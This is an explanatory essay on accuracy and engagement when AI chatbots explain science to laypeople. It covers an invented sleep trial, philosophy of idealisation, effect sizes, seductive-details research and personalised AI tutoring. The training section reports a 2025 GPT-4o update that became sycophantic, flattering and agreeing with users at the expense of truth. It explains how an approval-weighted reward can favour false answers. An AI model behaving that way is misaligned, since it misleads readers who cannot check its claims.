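# Accuracy and engagement when AI explains science to laypeople

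## What can be lost or gained when an AI explains science to a layperson?

Science communication means explaining research to people who have no training in it. Journalists, teachers, doctors and museum guides have long done this, and many people now take their questions to a chatbot. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text by predicting which words come next, which it has learned to do from a vast amount of existing text. Someone with a new diagnosis can paste in a medical paper and ask what it means. If the answer is too hard, they can ask for a simpler or funnier one and get it in seconds.

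Every explanation for a layperson leaves something out, because few people want the full paper and fewer could follow it. The explainer also adds things, such as a comparison with something familiar or a friendly word. These choices can affect whether a reader understands the research or stops reading early, and they can also leave the reader sure of something the researchers never found.

### Accuracy, engagement and learning

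"A good explanation" can mean at least three things, and success at one is a poor guide to the others.

An explanation is accurate if what it says, and what it leads the reader to believe, is true and no stronger than the evidence. A passage can leave a false impression even when every sentence in it is true. When an explanation summarises a particular text, such as a research paper, researchers often check the narrower property of fidelity, which is agreement with that text. A summary with perfect fidelity can still be inaccurate if the paper is wrong. Researchers may also check coverage, the share of the paper's key points that the summary conveys.

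Engagement is how well an explanation attracts and holds a person's attention. Researchers and companies measure it by reported interest, time spent, messages sent, return visits or approving ratings, and these measures can conflict. A clear answer may score lower than a muddled one on time spent and messages sent, because the reader understands it quickly and ends the conversation.

Learning is the knowledge or ability a reader gains from an explanation. Researchers usually measure it with a comprehension test, which has right and wrong answers. Asking readers whether they feel they understood measures something different and gives much more favorable results.

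Accuracy and engagement conflict partly because readers have short attention spans. Qualifications such as "on average" or "in people over 60" are usually the dullest part of a sentence, so a writer who wants to please readers will cut them first. Large effects are also more interesting to read about than small ones, and jokes take up space that could be used to give another reason for a claim.

Engagement can help people learn, because readers who stop partway through an explanation miss the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people open each of two true explanations. Twenty finish the drier one, and all of them understand it. Sixty finish the livelier one, and 45 of them understand it. The livelier text has a lower success rate among those who finish, but it teaches more than twice as many people. If it were false, however, those 45 people would have a good grasp of a wrong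 explanation.

### One trial, four explanations

The following trial and its results are invented. Researchers randomly assigned 400 adults over 60 with insomnia either to take evening walks or to join a control group. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups at the start, so a later difference that is too big for chance must come from the walks. The trial ran for 12 weeks, and the researchers did not measure memory. The walkers fell asleep 7 minutes sooner on average than the controls.

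Here are four ways to explain it.

- Dry and exact: "In a 12-week randomised trial of 400 adults over 60 with insomnia, those who took evening walks fell asleep a mean of 7 minutes sooner than controls. The trial did not measure memory."
- Simplified but true: "In a study of older people with insomnia, those who took evening walks fell asleep about 7 minutes sooner, on average, than a comparison group."
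- Lively but true: "Anyone who has lain in the dark willing sleep to come knows how long seven minutes can feel. In a 12-week trial, people over 60 with insomnia cut about that much off the wait, on average, by taking an evening walk."
- Lively but false: "An evening walk cures insomnia and sharpens your memory."

The nine-word false version contains several errors. "Cures" presents a seven-minute improvement as the end of the problem. The claim about memory has no support. The sentence also leaves out who was studied and uses "you", though the reader may be 35 and sleep well. Overgeneralisation means stating a finding for more people, conditions or times than the study supports. Researchers have also counted this error in language models' summaries of real papers.

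The lively but true version shows that the liveliness did not cause the damage. It still needs careful wording, though. "Seven more minutes of sleep" would have been wrong, because the trial recorded only how long people took to fall asleep, and people who fall asleep sooner may also wake sooner.

The harder cases lie between the simplified version and the false one. A simplification becomes a distortion when the missing detail would have changed what the reader concludes. Without "about 7 minutes", the walkers merely "fell asleep sooner", which is true, but some readers will picture an hour. Without "older", the finding seems to apply to students too. If the study also goes unmentioned, the result is "Evening walks help people with insomnia fall asleep". Many people would accept that sentence, but a reader with severe insomnia might stop a treatment that works because of it. The simplified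 version had already left out the 400 participants, the 12 weeks and the word "randomised", but hardly any lay reader would have drawn a different conclusion from having them, so the amount of detail lost is the wrong measure of distortion.

### Falsehoods that help

A rule that explainers may leave things out but never say anything false would be stricter and easier to apply, but scientists themselves break it.

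The standard example is the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, where p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a fixed number. If the volume stays the same and the temperature rises, the pressure rises in proportion, which is why a sealed can in a fire is dangerous. The law treats a gas as a collection of points that exert no force on one another, which is not true of any real gas. Philosophers call a false assumption of this kind an idealisation, and Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, separates it from the law that it makes possible. Only the law has to be approximately true of the gases it explains.

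Catherine Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard, calls such devices "felicitous falsehoods" and argues in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022) that they help because they are inaccurate. At low pressure, the forces between molecules make almost no difference to how a gas behaves, and a model that omits those forces makes this clear. Physicists have a more exact formula, the virial equation, which they can make as precise as they like by adding terms. They still use the simple law because in many situations the extra terms add nothing useful and hide the pattern. Potochnik argues similarly that an explanation has to help someone understand as well as be accurate, and that leaving out true but distracting detail serves that purpose.

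Elgin supports the point with the philosopher of language Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should not give more information than the occasion requires. Listeners assume that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant, so even the dry, exact account of the walking trial can mislead. A lay reader who reads "The trial did not measure memory" may well wonder why memory came up, and may come away with a vague idea that walking is linked to memory.

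Other philosophers want to keep truth as the standard. In *Mirrors without warnings*, Frigg and Nguyen reply to Elgin that the puzzle arises only if one reads scientific models literally, and that nobody should. The dispute matters less for a lay explanation than it may seem to, since Potochnik grants that even an idealised explanation must meet some standard of accuracy. Both sides also assume that the user knows what the model leaves out.

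Teachers also start learners off with simplified and often strictly false explanations, which the biologist Jack Cohen and the mathematician Ian Stewart named "lies-to-children" in the 1990s. Teachers tell children, for example, that they cannot take 3 from 2, and introduce negative numbers later. Gaszczyk, in *Helping others to understand*, describes a primary-school teacher who says that humans descended from apes, knowing that humans and great apes share a common ancestor. Another teaches the Bohr model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus in neat orbits. Gaszczyk defends both teachers, arguing that an explanation is proper if it puts the audience in a position to understand the thing explained, even partially. "Humans descended from apes" and "humans descended from frogs" are both false, but only the first gives a child a rough grasp of where humans belong.

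### What a lay reader cannot discard

One objection is that lay readers cannot tell which parts of a simplified explanation to ignore. The ideal gas law assumes that particles exert no force on one another, which would mean that steam could never turn to water. A physicist who uses the law knows its limits and does not draw that conclusion. Elgin argues that using a model correctly requires this knowledge, and warns that an inaccuracy that illuminates in one context may mislead in another. Lay readers ask for an explanation because they lack that knowledge. If they read "An evening walk cures insomnia," they cannot tell from the sentence that "cures" should not be taken literally.

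The problem is less serious in schools because teachers can correct a falsehood in a later year. Lepoutre (2025) points out in *Educational Falsehoods* that teachers often say that a theory is out of date, or mean to say so later, and that pupils come to expect that what they learn is not final. Someone who asks a chatbot only one question gets no such correction.

Lepoutre argues that a falsehood can educate people who take it for the truth. Lepoutre's example is the ozone "hole" over Antarctica. Scientists had found that the ozone layer was severely thinned but had no actual hole, and one referee objected to the word "hole" in a research paper. The colours in satellite images then made the edge of the thinned area look sharper than the measurements showed. People who believed in a literal hole were mistaken about the atmosphere, but they understood that something was badly wrong with the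 layer that protects the planet from ultraviolet rays. Lepoutre treats the false belief as a real drawback and asks whether the gain in understanding outweighs it.

Lepoutre restricts that defence to matters that are complex and pressing, where the public is uninformed and other communicators actively spread misunderstanding. A question about evening walks meets almost none of these conditions. The true result can be stated in one sentence, it isn't urgent, and the reader can ask a follow-up question. Some topics people ask chatbots about, such as vaccines in a pandemic, will come closer to the ozone case, but even there the explainer would have to show that an honest account could not work.

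Walsh and Currie's *Caricatures, Myths, and White Lies* (2015) is about how lecturers teach the history of philosophy, but its distinction between caricatures and myths is useful here. A caricature is a distortion that improves students' understanding of the subject or leaves it unharmed. A myth undermines that understanding, even if it has some other benefit, and Walsh and Currie hold that teachers are not justified in using one. By this standard, the false account of the walking trial is a myth. It might get people out of the house in the evening, which would probably do them good, but they would understand the research less well than before.

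### A working test

A practical test for distortion follows from all this: does the reader now believe or do something the evidence does not support?

The false version of the walking trial fails at once. The other three should pass with most readers, though the stray mention of memory is a concern. "Evening walks help people with insomnia fall asleep" passes if a reader takes it to mean a small average benefit, but fails if it leads them to throw away a prescription. Somebody has to ask readers how large they think the benefit was, whom it applies to and whether memory improved, because inspecting the sentence can't settle such a case.

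The test ignores the explainer's intentions because a language model's intentions are hard to establish, and a reader who skips treatment because of an error is harmed whether or not the error was deliberate. People do care about intentions, though. Gaszczyk reports an experiment, run with Krogulska, in which participants read identical false explanations and were much more likely to call the speaker a liar when the speaker meant to deceive.

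If applied strictly, the test is harsher than Elgin or Potochnik would want. A pupil may learn a lot from the Bohr model, but if they believe that electrons really run in circular tracks, they still believe something false. A short warning that the picture is simplified would fix this, but Gaszczyk objects that such warnings can confuse young pupils and get in the way of learning. That may be true of ten-year-olds, but it is much less convincing for an adult deciding what to do about insomnia, when the warning can be as short as "about 7 minutes, on average".

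The test also has a gap, because an explanation so thin that it leaves the reader with no new beliefs will pass. The test catches harm to accuracy, so learning needs a separate check, which could cover much more than whether the reader picked up facts. Matthew Slater's *How to Justify Teaching False Science* (2008) argues that science lessons should convey how science works as a human endeavour instead of stocking pupils with facts.

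### How training shapes an explanation

One reason a language model might produce the false version is how developers fine-tune it. After the model has learned to predict text, they train it further on chosen examples to change how it behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the training process scores each one, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

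The score is the reward, the number that training tries to raise. It usually combines several signals, among them whether the answer is correct and whether users like it, and the weights on those signals matter a great deal. In the simplest case, with only two signals,

reward = a × accuracy + b × approval,

where a and b are weights that the developers choose. Suppose that a false answer pleases readers more than a true one. It earns the higher reward whenever b times the gain in approval exceeds a times the loss in accuracy. Nobody has to want false answers for this to happen. It is enough that b is large, or that the accuracy signal misses the error.

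In April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks alongside several other changes. The new model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of the truth, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In its early assessment, the company said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback is useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users can give a thumbs-up to an answer they like without knowing that it is wrong. For example, a reader who is told that a trial found walking cures insomnia can't tell, when clicking, that the trial found no such thing.

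### How to read an effect size

Studies of explanations mostly compare groups, for instance readers of a lively text with readers of a plain one, and report the result as an effect size. This is the difference between the two groups' averages in units of the spread of individual scores:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals differ. Hedges' g is closely related to Cohen's d but includes a small correction for studies with few participants, and readers can treat the two alike. A common rule of thumb calls an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

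If the time people take to fall asleep in the walking trial has a standard deviation of 28 minutes, the seven-minute difference gives d = 7 / 28 = 0.25. If the times in the two groups follow bell-shaped curves of the same width, the average walker falls asleep sooner than about 60% of the controls. A randomly chosen walker falls asleep before a randomly chosen control about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if walking had no effect, so the benefit is real but far from a cure. If people had differed less, with a standard deviation of 14 minutes, the same seven minutes would have given d = 0.5.

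An effect size is also an estimate. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 28 minutes, it runs from about 1.5 to 12.5 minutes, or roughly 0.05 to 0.45 in units of d. A trial of this size is therefore too small to distinguish a trivial benefit from a moderate one.

A livelier text might raise reported interest by 0.5 and lower comprehension test scores by 0.2, measured in the same unit. Those figures alone can't show whether the trade is a good one, because that depends on how many more people read the livelier text to the end and whether what they learned from it was true.

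## Do interesting but irrelevant details help or harm learning?

The simplest way to liven up an explanation is to add something interesting. An account of the evening-walk trial could mention that Charles Dickens used to walk the streets of London until sunrise when he couldn't sleep. That is true, and most readers will like it better than anything about averages, but it is irrelevant to what the trial found. Educational psychologists call this a seductive detail, meaning interesting material that does not serve the point of the lesson. Adding one leaves every other sentence unchanged, so any harm it does would come from changing what readers take from those sentences.

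### The first experiments

Garner, Gillingham and White began this line of research in 1989. Tislar and Steelman (2021), in *Inconsistent seduction*, describe the design, which later studies copied. People read a passage that either stuck to information relevant to the main topic or also included interesting but irrelevant details. The researchers then asked them for just the really important information. All the main ideas were given by 93% of those who read the version without the details, but only 43% of those who read the version with them. The second group was also likely to list some of the irrelevant details as important.

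That gap is very large, but part of it may be unrelated to how interesting the added details were. The version with those details was nearly 40% longer, so its readers had more to remember, and they had no hint about which parts to remember.

The best-known materials in the field come from Harp and Mayer, who published experiments in 1997 and 1998 using an illustrated text that explains how lightning forms through a chain of causes and effects. A sentence or picture counted as a seductive detail if it was entertaining and unrelated to any step in the chain, even if it was about lightning in general. Pictures with short anecdotes about lightning strikes met both conditions. In the 1997 study, some students read the plain text, while others read it with added sentences, pictures or both.

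Harp and Mayer then tested whether students could recall the main ideas and solve new problems, such as how to make lightning less intense. Researchers call the second a transfer test. Mayer, Heiser and Lonn, who used an animated version of the lightning lesson, treat success on it as the sign of understanding. In Harp and Mayer's study, every group given extras did worse on both tests than the plain-text group but reported more emotional interest, so interest ratings alone would have favored the less effective texts.

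### Why a true sentence might do harm

Researchers have proposed four main explanations, and the Dickens sentence can illustrate each of them.

According to the attention account, readers linger over the detail about Dickens and skim the description of the trial. If so, they should spend less time on the main text when the detail is included, and pointing out the main ideas should help them learn.

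According to the broken-chain account, the detail about Dickens comes between two steps of the explanation, and readers fail to connect them. If so, readers should slow down at the sentence just after the detail as they try to return to the explanation. Signposts that show how the steps connect should help.

Another possibility is that the detail activates the wrong prior knowledge. Readers would decide that the passage is about sleepless writers and interpret the rest of it that way. A detail should then do the most harm at the start of the passage and the least at the end. Johnson, Braasch and Kreuz note in *Detrimental Effects of Seductive Details on Multiple Text Inference Generation* that this account makes no prediction about reading times, unlike the attention and broken-chain accounts.

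According to the overload account, irrelevant details harm learning by taking up working memory, the small mental store in which people hold and combine what they are currently thinking about. The detail about Dickens uses room needed to understand the trial. If this account is right, the harm should be greatest for people with little working memory and for difficult lessons, and should disappear when there is room to spare.

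Harp and Mayer (1998) tried to distinguish some of these explanations by testing remedies. They highlighted the main ideas in one experiment, stated the learning objectives in another and added signposts in a third. None of this reduced the harm. In the fourth experiment, putting the details at the beginning increased the harm and putting them at the end reduced it, as the wrong-knowledge account predicts. *The impact of seductive details and signaling on analogical transfer* reports that seductive details in a written case lowered transfer by d = 0.51 among 73 trainee teachers, and that highlighting the key text also made no difference. But a remedy's failure is weak evidence against an explanation, since the highlighting may not have been strong enough to redirect attention.

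Other findings favour the attention account. In *Processing and recall differences among seductive details* (1998), readers spent longer on one type of seductive detail than on the main ideas, and remembered it better. *Does high perceptual load assist in reducing the seductive details effect?* (2021) compared lessons that made heavy or light demands on perception. The details harmed learning only when the demands were light, perhaps because heavy demands left learners no spare attention for them.

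Some evidence also supports the overload explanation. In *Decorative animations impair recall and are a source of extraneous cognitive load*, Pink and Newton (2020) link the harm from decorative animations to the extra mental work they cause. Tislar and Steelman cite studies in which people did better with seductive details than without them if they had more working memory or an easier lesson.

In what may be the most useful experiment for people who write explanations, Eitel, Bender and Renkl (2019) found that seductive details harmed learning only when learners had not been told the details were irrelevant. As Grice's maxim would suggest, readers without that warning probably look for a connection between Dickens and the seven minutes. The result does not establish which of the four accounts is right, since looking for a connection also takes up attention and working memory. It does suggest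 an easy remedy, which is to tell readers when a detail is an aside.

### How large is the harm?

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average effect. Rey's 2012 meta-analysis of 39 studies found that seductive details lowered recall by an effect size of 0.30 and transfer by 0.48. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* describes a larger meta-analysis, published by Kripa Sundararajan and Olusola Adesope in 2020, that covered 58 studies and more than 7,500 students. The overall effect in that meta-analysis was g = −0.33, according to *Seductive details*, a summary by the Australian Catholic University (ACU). The minus sign means that learners given the details did worse.

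The harm was greater on paper than on screens, and greater when the details were frequent or when learners could not control the pace. ACU also reports a large effect (−0.70) for details at the end of the material, the opposite of what Harp and Mayer found. Harp and Mayer's comparison is cleaner because they moved the same details around within one lesson, while a meta-analysis compares studies that also differ in other ways. Still, the conflict weakens the wrong-knowledge account, which depends heavily on the order of presentation.

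*Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, a newer meta-analysis presented in April 2026, pooled 177 effects from 50 studies. The average effect was g = −0.16, about half the 2020 figure. The harm was largest for comprehension, followed by recall and then transfer.

If scores follow a bell curve, as in the walking trial calculation, the newer estimate (g = −0.16) means that the average learner without the details outscores about 56% of those who had them. With the older estimate (g = −0.33), the figure is 63%. On an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points, the loss is about 2.4 points by the newer estimate and 5 by the older one. Neither loss is severe, and a teacher comparing two ordinary classes probably wouldn't notice the smaller one.

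Several things probably explain the difference. The 2020 analysis had about one effect per study (68 from 58 papers), while the 2026 analysis had more than three and used a multi-level model to account for the similarity between results from the same study. Including every outcome a study measured, even the unimpressive ones, often lowers the average. Publication bias probably matters too. Small studies are more likely to be published if they find a large effect, and Tislar and Steelman cite a 2019 warning that this may have inflated the earlier estimates. The effect varied with sample size in the 2026 analysis, which is consistent with publication bias but could have other causes. The two analyses also drew on different sets of studies. The smaller estimate seems safer to plan with.

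The 2026 analysis also examined how seductive details harm learning. Psychologists divide mental effort during a lesson into intrinsic load (from the difficulty of the subject), extraneous load (from the way the lesson presents it), and germane load (from building an understanding). Seductive details were associated with higher extraneous load, which was associated with lower scores. The other two kinds of load did not explain the effect. This fits the overload account best but doesn't rule out the others, because readers who were distracted or lost track of the explanation may also report that the lesson was needlessly hard.

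### The other side

Results differ a lot between studies, which an average of −0.16 doesn't show. Of the 39 studies in Rey's analysis, 11 supported the effect, 13 had mixed results and 15 did not support it. Nine papers in a 2019 special issue of *Applied Cognitive Psychology* on the subject tested the effect directly. Five found harm, two found a benefit and two found neither. One of the papers that found no harm used the lightning text.

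Critics have long complained that many experiments changed more than one thing at a time. The added details made the passage longer and sometimes harder to read. Some of the "irrelevant" details were arguably relevant, and some of the "dull" texts were already interesting. In 2008, Mayer and colleagues controlled for length by comparing very interesting details with boring ones of about the same number of words. Recall was the same in both groups, but the interesting details led to lower transfer scores, so length alone can't explain the harm.

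Tislar and Steelman tried to fix several of these problems. They gave 132 undergraduates a 987-word lesson on plate tectonics. One group read only the lesson, and the other two read it with about 460 extra words of either low-interest or high-interest details. Other people had rated every statement for interest and importance, and the two sets of details matched in reading level. Half the students also received a printed list of learning objectives. The final comparison excluded 22 students who had already studied the subject.

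Among students given objectives, high-interest details lowered scores, as usual. Out of 10 points on the core content, these students averaged 9.4 with no extra details, 9.6 with low-interest details and 8.8 with high-interest ones. On the five-point transfer test, the averages were 4.1, 4.1 and 3.4. Among students without objectives, the details did no such harm, and those who read low-interest details scored higher on the transfer test than those who read none, by 4.4 to 3.7. This is nearly the reverse of what Tislar and Steelman expected, because a list of objectives should help readers recognise what they can ignore. The groups also reported about the same mental effort, which doesn't fit the overload account well, although a single question about effort is a crude measure. With only 16 to 22 students in each group, some of this may be chance. I would not take it as evidence that objectives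 are harmful, and two earlier studies that Tislar and Steelman cite found that objectives raised scores.

Classroom studies are rare and have mostly found no effect on learning. Maloy and colleagues (2019) tested seductive details in a flipped classroom, where students study the lecture material before class, and found no overall difference in learning. Students with more prior knowledge and more working memory seemed to benefit. Hardway (2018) found that adding a video to a classroom lesson neither helped nor hurt learning, and didn't make students more interested.

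Prior knowledge probably affects learning more than interesting but irrelevant ("seductive") details do. In *Seductive Details*, Sundararajan (2018) gave 169 people material with four levels of these details, from none to the full amount, and found that prior knowledge predicted how much they learned regardless of the level. This finding doesn't help laypeople much, since by definition they have little prior knowledge.

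The strongest reason to doubt the practical importance of these experiments is that they hold constant whether people keep reading, which interesting details are supposed to change. Most sessions lasted only 6 to 12 minutes, and the participants had agreed to take part. Someone reading about insomnia at home can stop after two sentences. Suppose that everyone who finishes a plain explanation gains one standard deviation on a test, that everyone who finishes the version with asides gains 0.16 standard deviations less, and that people who give up gain nothing. The asides then make up for this loss if they raise the number of finishers by about 19%, say from 20 readers in 100 to 24. If the loss is 0.33 standard deviations, the number has to rise from 20 to 30. Either increase is conceivable, but the standard experiments can't show whether it happens.

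Interest may also help people learn over months or years. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026), on AI in education, draws on Renninger and Hidi's model, in which interest develops in four phases. Something triggers a passing interest, the situation sustains it, a personal interest emerges, and eventually the person maintains it without much outside help. An aside about Dickens might be the trigger, but a ten-minute experiment would detect only its immediate harm to learning because the benefit would come later.

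Evidence for such long-term gains comes from relevant material. In *The Role of Situational Interest in Personalized Learning*, Bernacki and Walkington worked with 150 high-school students and fitted four units of algebra problems to their interests. These students reported more interest during the units than classmates with standard problems, and that interest predicted how accurately and efficiently they worked. The personalized problems also affected their classroom exam results and their later interest in mathematics. The students' hobbies supplied the setting of the problems they had to solve, rather than appearing as fun facts beside the algebra.

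### When a tutor can write asides without limit

An AI tutor can write a new aside in every answer and fit it to what it knows about the reader, whereas a textbook has the same few asides for everyone. No published experiment appears to have compared a language model's explanation with the same explanation plus irrelevant asides written by the model. In the closest experiment, from *Hints vs Distractions in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Blancas-Muñoz, Vouloutsi and colleagues, 2018), a robot tutor gave learners either hints or distractions, which were jokes or curious facts. Hints and curious facts seemed to work better than jokes.

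Irrelevant details may do less harm in chatbot answers because people read these answers on a screen and at their own pace, and both conditions were associated with less harm in the 2020 meta-analysis. The bigger worry is that a model told to be fun may add such details to every paragraph. Each one could also be false, a risk the experiments didn't have to consider because researchers wrote and checked their details in advance. Readers have little reason to check a claim that doesn't matter to the explanation.

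### Examples fitted to the reader's interests

An explanation can be personalised without adding irrelevant details. For example, a basketball fan could learn Newton's third law from a player jumping for a rebound, who pushes down on the floor while the floor pushes up on the player with equal force. The basketball example is relevant because it illustrates the law. A remark about the player's salary would be a seductive detail because, even if the fan enjoyed it, it wouldn't help explain the law.

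*Designing AI Tutors for Interest-Based Learning* (2026) found that human tutors built the lesson around the student's interest in 11 sessions, and in 3 wrote the explanation first and then looked for places to insert the interest. Tutors commonly took the second approach when they knew little about the student's hobby, and without that knowledge, their examples could feel forced and distracting.

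Fitting material to learners' interests seems to help on average. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) pooled 34 publications and found gains of 0.55 in reported interest, 0.48 in retention and 0.36 in transfer. The retention gain was larger in studies without proper random assignment, so the true gain is probably smaller. The transfer result is based on only 375 learners. Walkington, Bernacki and colleagues (2024) call earlier results mixed in *The Effect of an Intervention Personalizing Mathematics*.

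The most informative study with a language model is *PAIGE* (Do, Shafqat and colleagues, 2024), which turned textbook chapters into AI-generated podcasts and randomly assigned 180 American college students to hear a personalised podcast, hear a general one or read the chapter. The system personalised each podcast using the student's major, interests, age group and preferred way of learning. Each group had 20 students, and the test had ten questions.

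| Average correct answers out of 10 | Personalised podcast | General podcast | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 7.30 | 5.85 | 5.95 |
| Psychology | 5.70 | 4.75 | 4.80 |
| Government | 6.70 | 6.10 | 7.15 |
| All three | 6.57 | 5.57 | 5.97 |

The general podcast is the fair comparison for personalisation because the format is the same, and listeners to the personalised version answered about one more question in ten correctly. Do and colleagues conclude that this benefit depended on the subject, but their evidence is weaker than they say. They report a p-value below 0.01, but their test statistic, F(4, 171) = 2.27, corresponds to about 0.06. If personalisation worked equally well in every subject, differences at least this large would still appear about 6% of the time. The listeners' comments do suggest a difference, though. Several in the government group found the links to their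 own lives irrelevant, and some called them distracting, as one would expect with seductive details.

Students rated both kinds of podcast 5.25 out of 7 for appeal, and appeal did not correlate with test scores. So personalisation improved learning without making the lesson more enjoyable. A familiar example may work mainly by connecting the new idea to something people already understand.

Smaller or less clear-cut studies also suggest that the approach can work. *Generative AI in the Classroom* (Tasdelen and Bodemer, 2025), a study of 114 German primary-school pupils, found higher interest and better performance when GPT-4 fitted mathematics material to pupils' interests. In *Learning in Context* (Lim, Zhang-Li and colleagues, 2025), 20 students used university course material rewritten for them and, after a single session, outscored 20 who used the standard text. *Towards an AI-Augmented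 Textbook* (Google's LearnLM Team, 2025) reports that 30 teenagers with a personalised textbook scored higher than 30 with an ordinary digital reader, both immediately and three days later. But the personalised version included quizzes, which all of its users took, so it is impossible to tell how much the personalisation contributed.

Matching a problem to a student's hobby does not guarantee interest. In *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026), middle-school students gave AI-personalised mathematics problems an average of 2.51 out of 5 for interest, and just over half of the ratings were a 1 or a 2.

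Personalised examples can also be wrong. In a sample printed by Lim and colleagues, the standard text includes the correct statement that neural networks originate from the way neurons in the brain are connected. In the version for a pianist, the model added that the way AI understands the world is "no different from the secret behind the moving melodies" that the pianist plays. This turns a loose historical connection into a claim of equivalence, and the pianist has no way of knowing that the model added it.

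The system searches for relevant documents before it rewrites a text. With this step, experts who compared the texts without knowing their source ranked the personalised version above the human-written original for both engagement and accuracy. Without it, the personalised version still scored far higher for engagement (67 against 36 on a scale derived from the experts' rankings) but slightly lower for accuracy (54 against 56).

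Readers may be able to partly check an analogy drawn from their own hobby. Bernstein and Sibia (2026), in *Flawed but Memorable*, showed ten computing students analogies that current models had built from the students' interests. Most found them more engaging or memorable than a generic technical explanation, and those who knew the hobby deeply spotted structural flaws that an outsider would have missed. But these students had already completed a course on the concepts. A beginner who plays chess can tell when the model gets chess wrong, but may not know whether the comparison fits the science.

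## Do stories and analogies teach science better than plain exposition?

A writer can cut an aside about Dickens without changing the account of the walking trial, but stories and analogies are harder to remove because they shape the whole explanation. A narrative text describes events that happen to characters, while an expository text sets out facts and reasons. An analogy explains something unfamiliar by matching it, part by part, with something familiar.

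When researchers present the same science as a story and as an essay, people understand and remember the story only slightly better, or no better. Stories do have an advantage over essays on average, but most of that evidence comes from comparing texts on different subjects.

### Why stories should be easier

*Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons to expect stories to be easier than essays. Stories resemble everyday life, where people pursue goals and run into obstacles, so readers can fill gaps from experience. If a character's friends leave her out of a party, readers understand that she feels hurt without being told. A beginner reading an essay on the kidney has no such experience to draw on. Children also hear stories years before they read essays, and stories tend to stir emotions, which help memory.

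Mar and colleagues then pooled 150 effects from 37 articles, covering 78 samples and 33,078 people. Stories did better than essays by g = 0.55 overall (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.79). The advantage was 0.48 for comprehension and 0.72 for memory. If scores follow a bell curve, the comprehension advantage means that the average story reader understands the material better than about 68% of essay readers do. This advantage is three times as large as the harm from seductive details in the newer of the two estimates.

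The number of participants is less impressive than it looks, since a single 2001 paper supplied nearly 25,000 of them. That paper doesn't determine the result, because the average stays between 0.48 and 0.59 whichever study is left out. Publication bias is a bigger worry. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, although when Mar and colleagues analysed the two outcomes separately, they found this pattern only for memory, not for comprehension. They also obtained two unpublished datasets, and all six comparisons in those favoured the expository text.

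Another meta-analysis covered only inference, which means connecting ideas that a text leaves unconnected. For example, someone who reads that Katie poured water on a bonfire and that the fire went out has to infer that the water put it out. *Inferential comprehension differences between narrative and expository texts* (Clinton, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) combined 19 studies with 1,714 participants and found that readers made inferences better with stories than with expository texts (g = 0.36, interval 0.07 to 0.66).

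### Most comparisons changed the subject too

If people find a story about two friends falling out easier than an essay on photosynthesis, that may be because of the subject. A fair test needs both texts to contain the same facts. Only eight of the 37 articles in the larger meta-analysis reported any attempt to match content, and they supplied 42 of the 150 effects.

The average advantage for stories in the eight matched studies was 0.57, almost the same as in the rest. Mar and colleagues take this as a sign that matching makes little difference. I think the evidence for that is weak, because the interval runs from −0.13 to 1.27, a range that includes both a slight disadvantage for stories and an advantage larger than almost any effect in education.

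The studies of inference have the same weakness. Clinton and colleagues note that the texts in their comparisons were almost always different, and the questions often were too. In four studies, the two groups read an identical text or at least identical key sentences. Three of those four found better inferences with exposition. In the neatest of the three, Zwaan (1994) gave everyone the same text but told some readers it was a news report and others it was literature. The readers who expected news built a better mental picture of the situation. People may work harder to connect a text with what they know when they believe it is meant to inform them.

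Older studies with matched content don't favour stories either. *Learning and memory of factual content from narrative and expository text* (Wolfe and Mienko, 2007) lists several. Hartley found better recall for expository texts, as did Alvermann and colleagues on short-answer questions. Roller and Schreiner found no difference. Cunningham and Gall found that students learned equally from narrative and expository versions of textbook-style passages more than 40 pages long.

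### Three experiments that held the science fixed

Wolfe and Mienko ran their own experiment with 90 undergraduates and three short texts about the circulatory system. One was a story about Alex, who builds a machine to shrink himself, ends up in a woman's bloodstream and travels through it until she breathes him out. The second described the blood's path through the body in order, without the story. The third treated the heart, the vessels and the blood as separate topics. Students took a 40-point test, studied one text for five minutes, wrote down what they remembered and took the test again.

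The study measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that each student achieved. This averaged 17% for the story, 20% for the sequential text and 18% for the topical one, differences well within chance. Students who read the story about Alex recalled about half of the sentences in their text, compared with 36% for the other two groups. But they recalled only 38% of the 46 elements of science that all three texts shared, against 42% and 41% for the other groups, so the extra material they remembered was mostly about Alex.

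With only 30 students per text, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. It did find that the story worked best for students who began with about 4 points out of 40, and the sequential text for those who began with about 11. The topical text showed no such pattern. On Wolfe and Mienko's fitted curves, a reader starting from zero would achieve 21% of the possible improvement with the story and 11% with the sequential text. A reader starting with 11 points would achieve about 17% and 33%. So stories may help real beginners and hold back people who already know a little. I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, because each curve was fitted to only 30 data points.

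Ameseder, Devetak and Skubic (2025), in *Incidental Learning From Science Journalism*, used texts closer to what a layperson reads. They rewrote Austrian news articles on fatty acids, fructose and amino acids, each as a story and as an inverted pyramid, the standard news format, which puts the most important information first. The two versions were similar in length and readability and used the same scientific terms. The researchers randomly assigned 461 adults without expertise in nutrition to one article each and didn't tell them that a comprehension test would follow.

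Story readers scored higher than readers of the news version, with a correlation of r = 0.11 between format and score (d of roughly 0.2). A randomly chosen story reader outscored a randomly chosen news reader about 56% of the time, counting ties as half. This result comes from two topics and about 300 people, because the researchers dropped the test for the fructose article after finding it unreliable. Scores were low for both versions, with a median of one point out of four for each.

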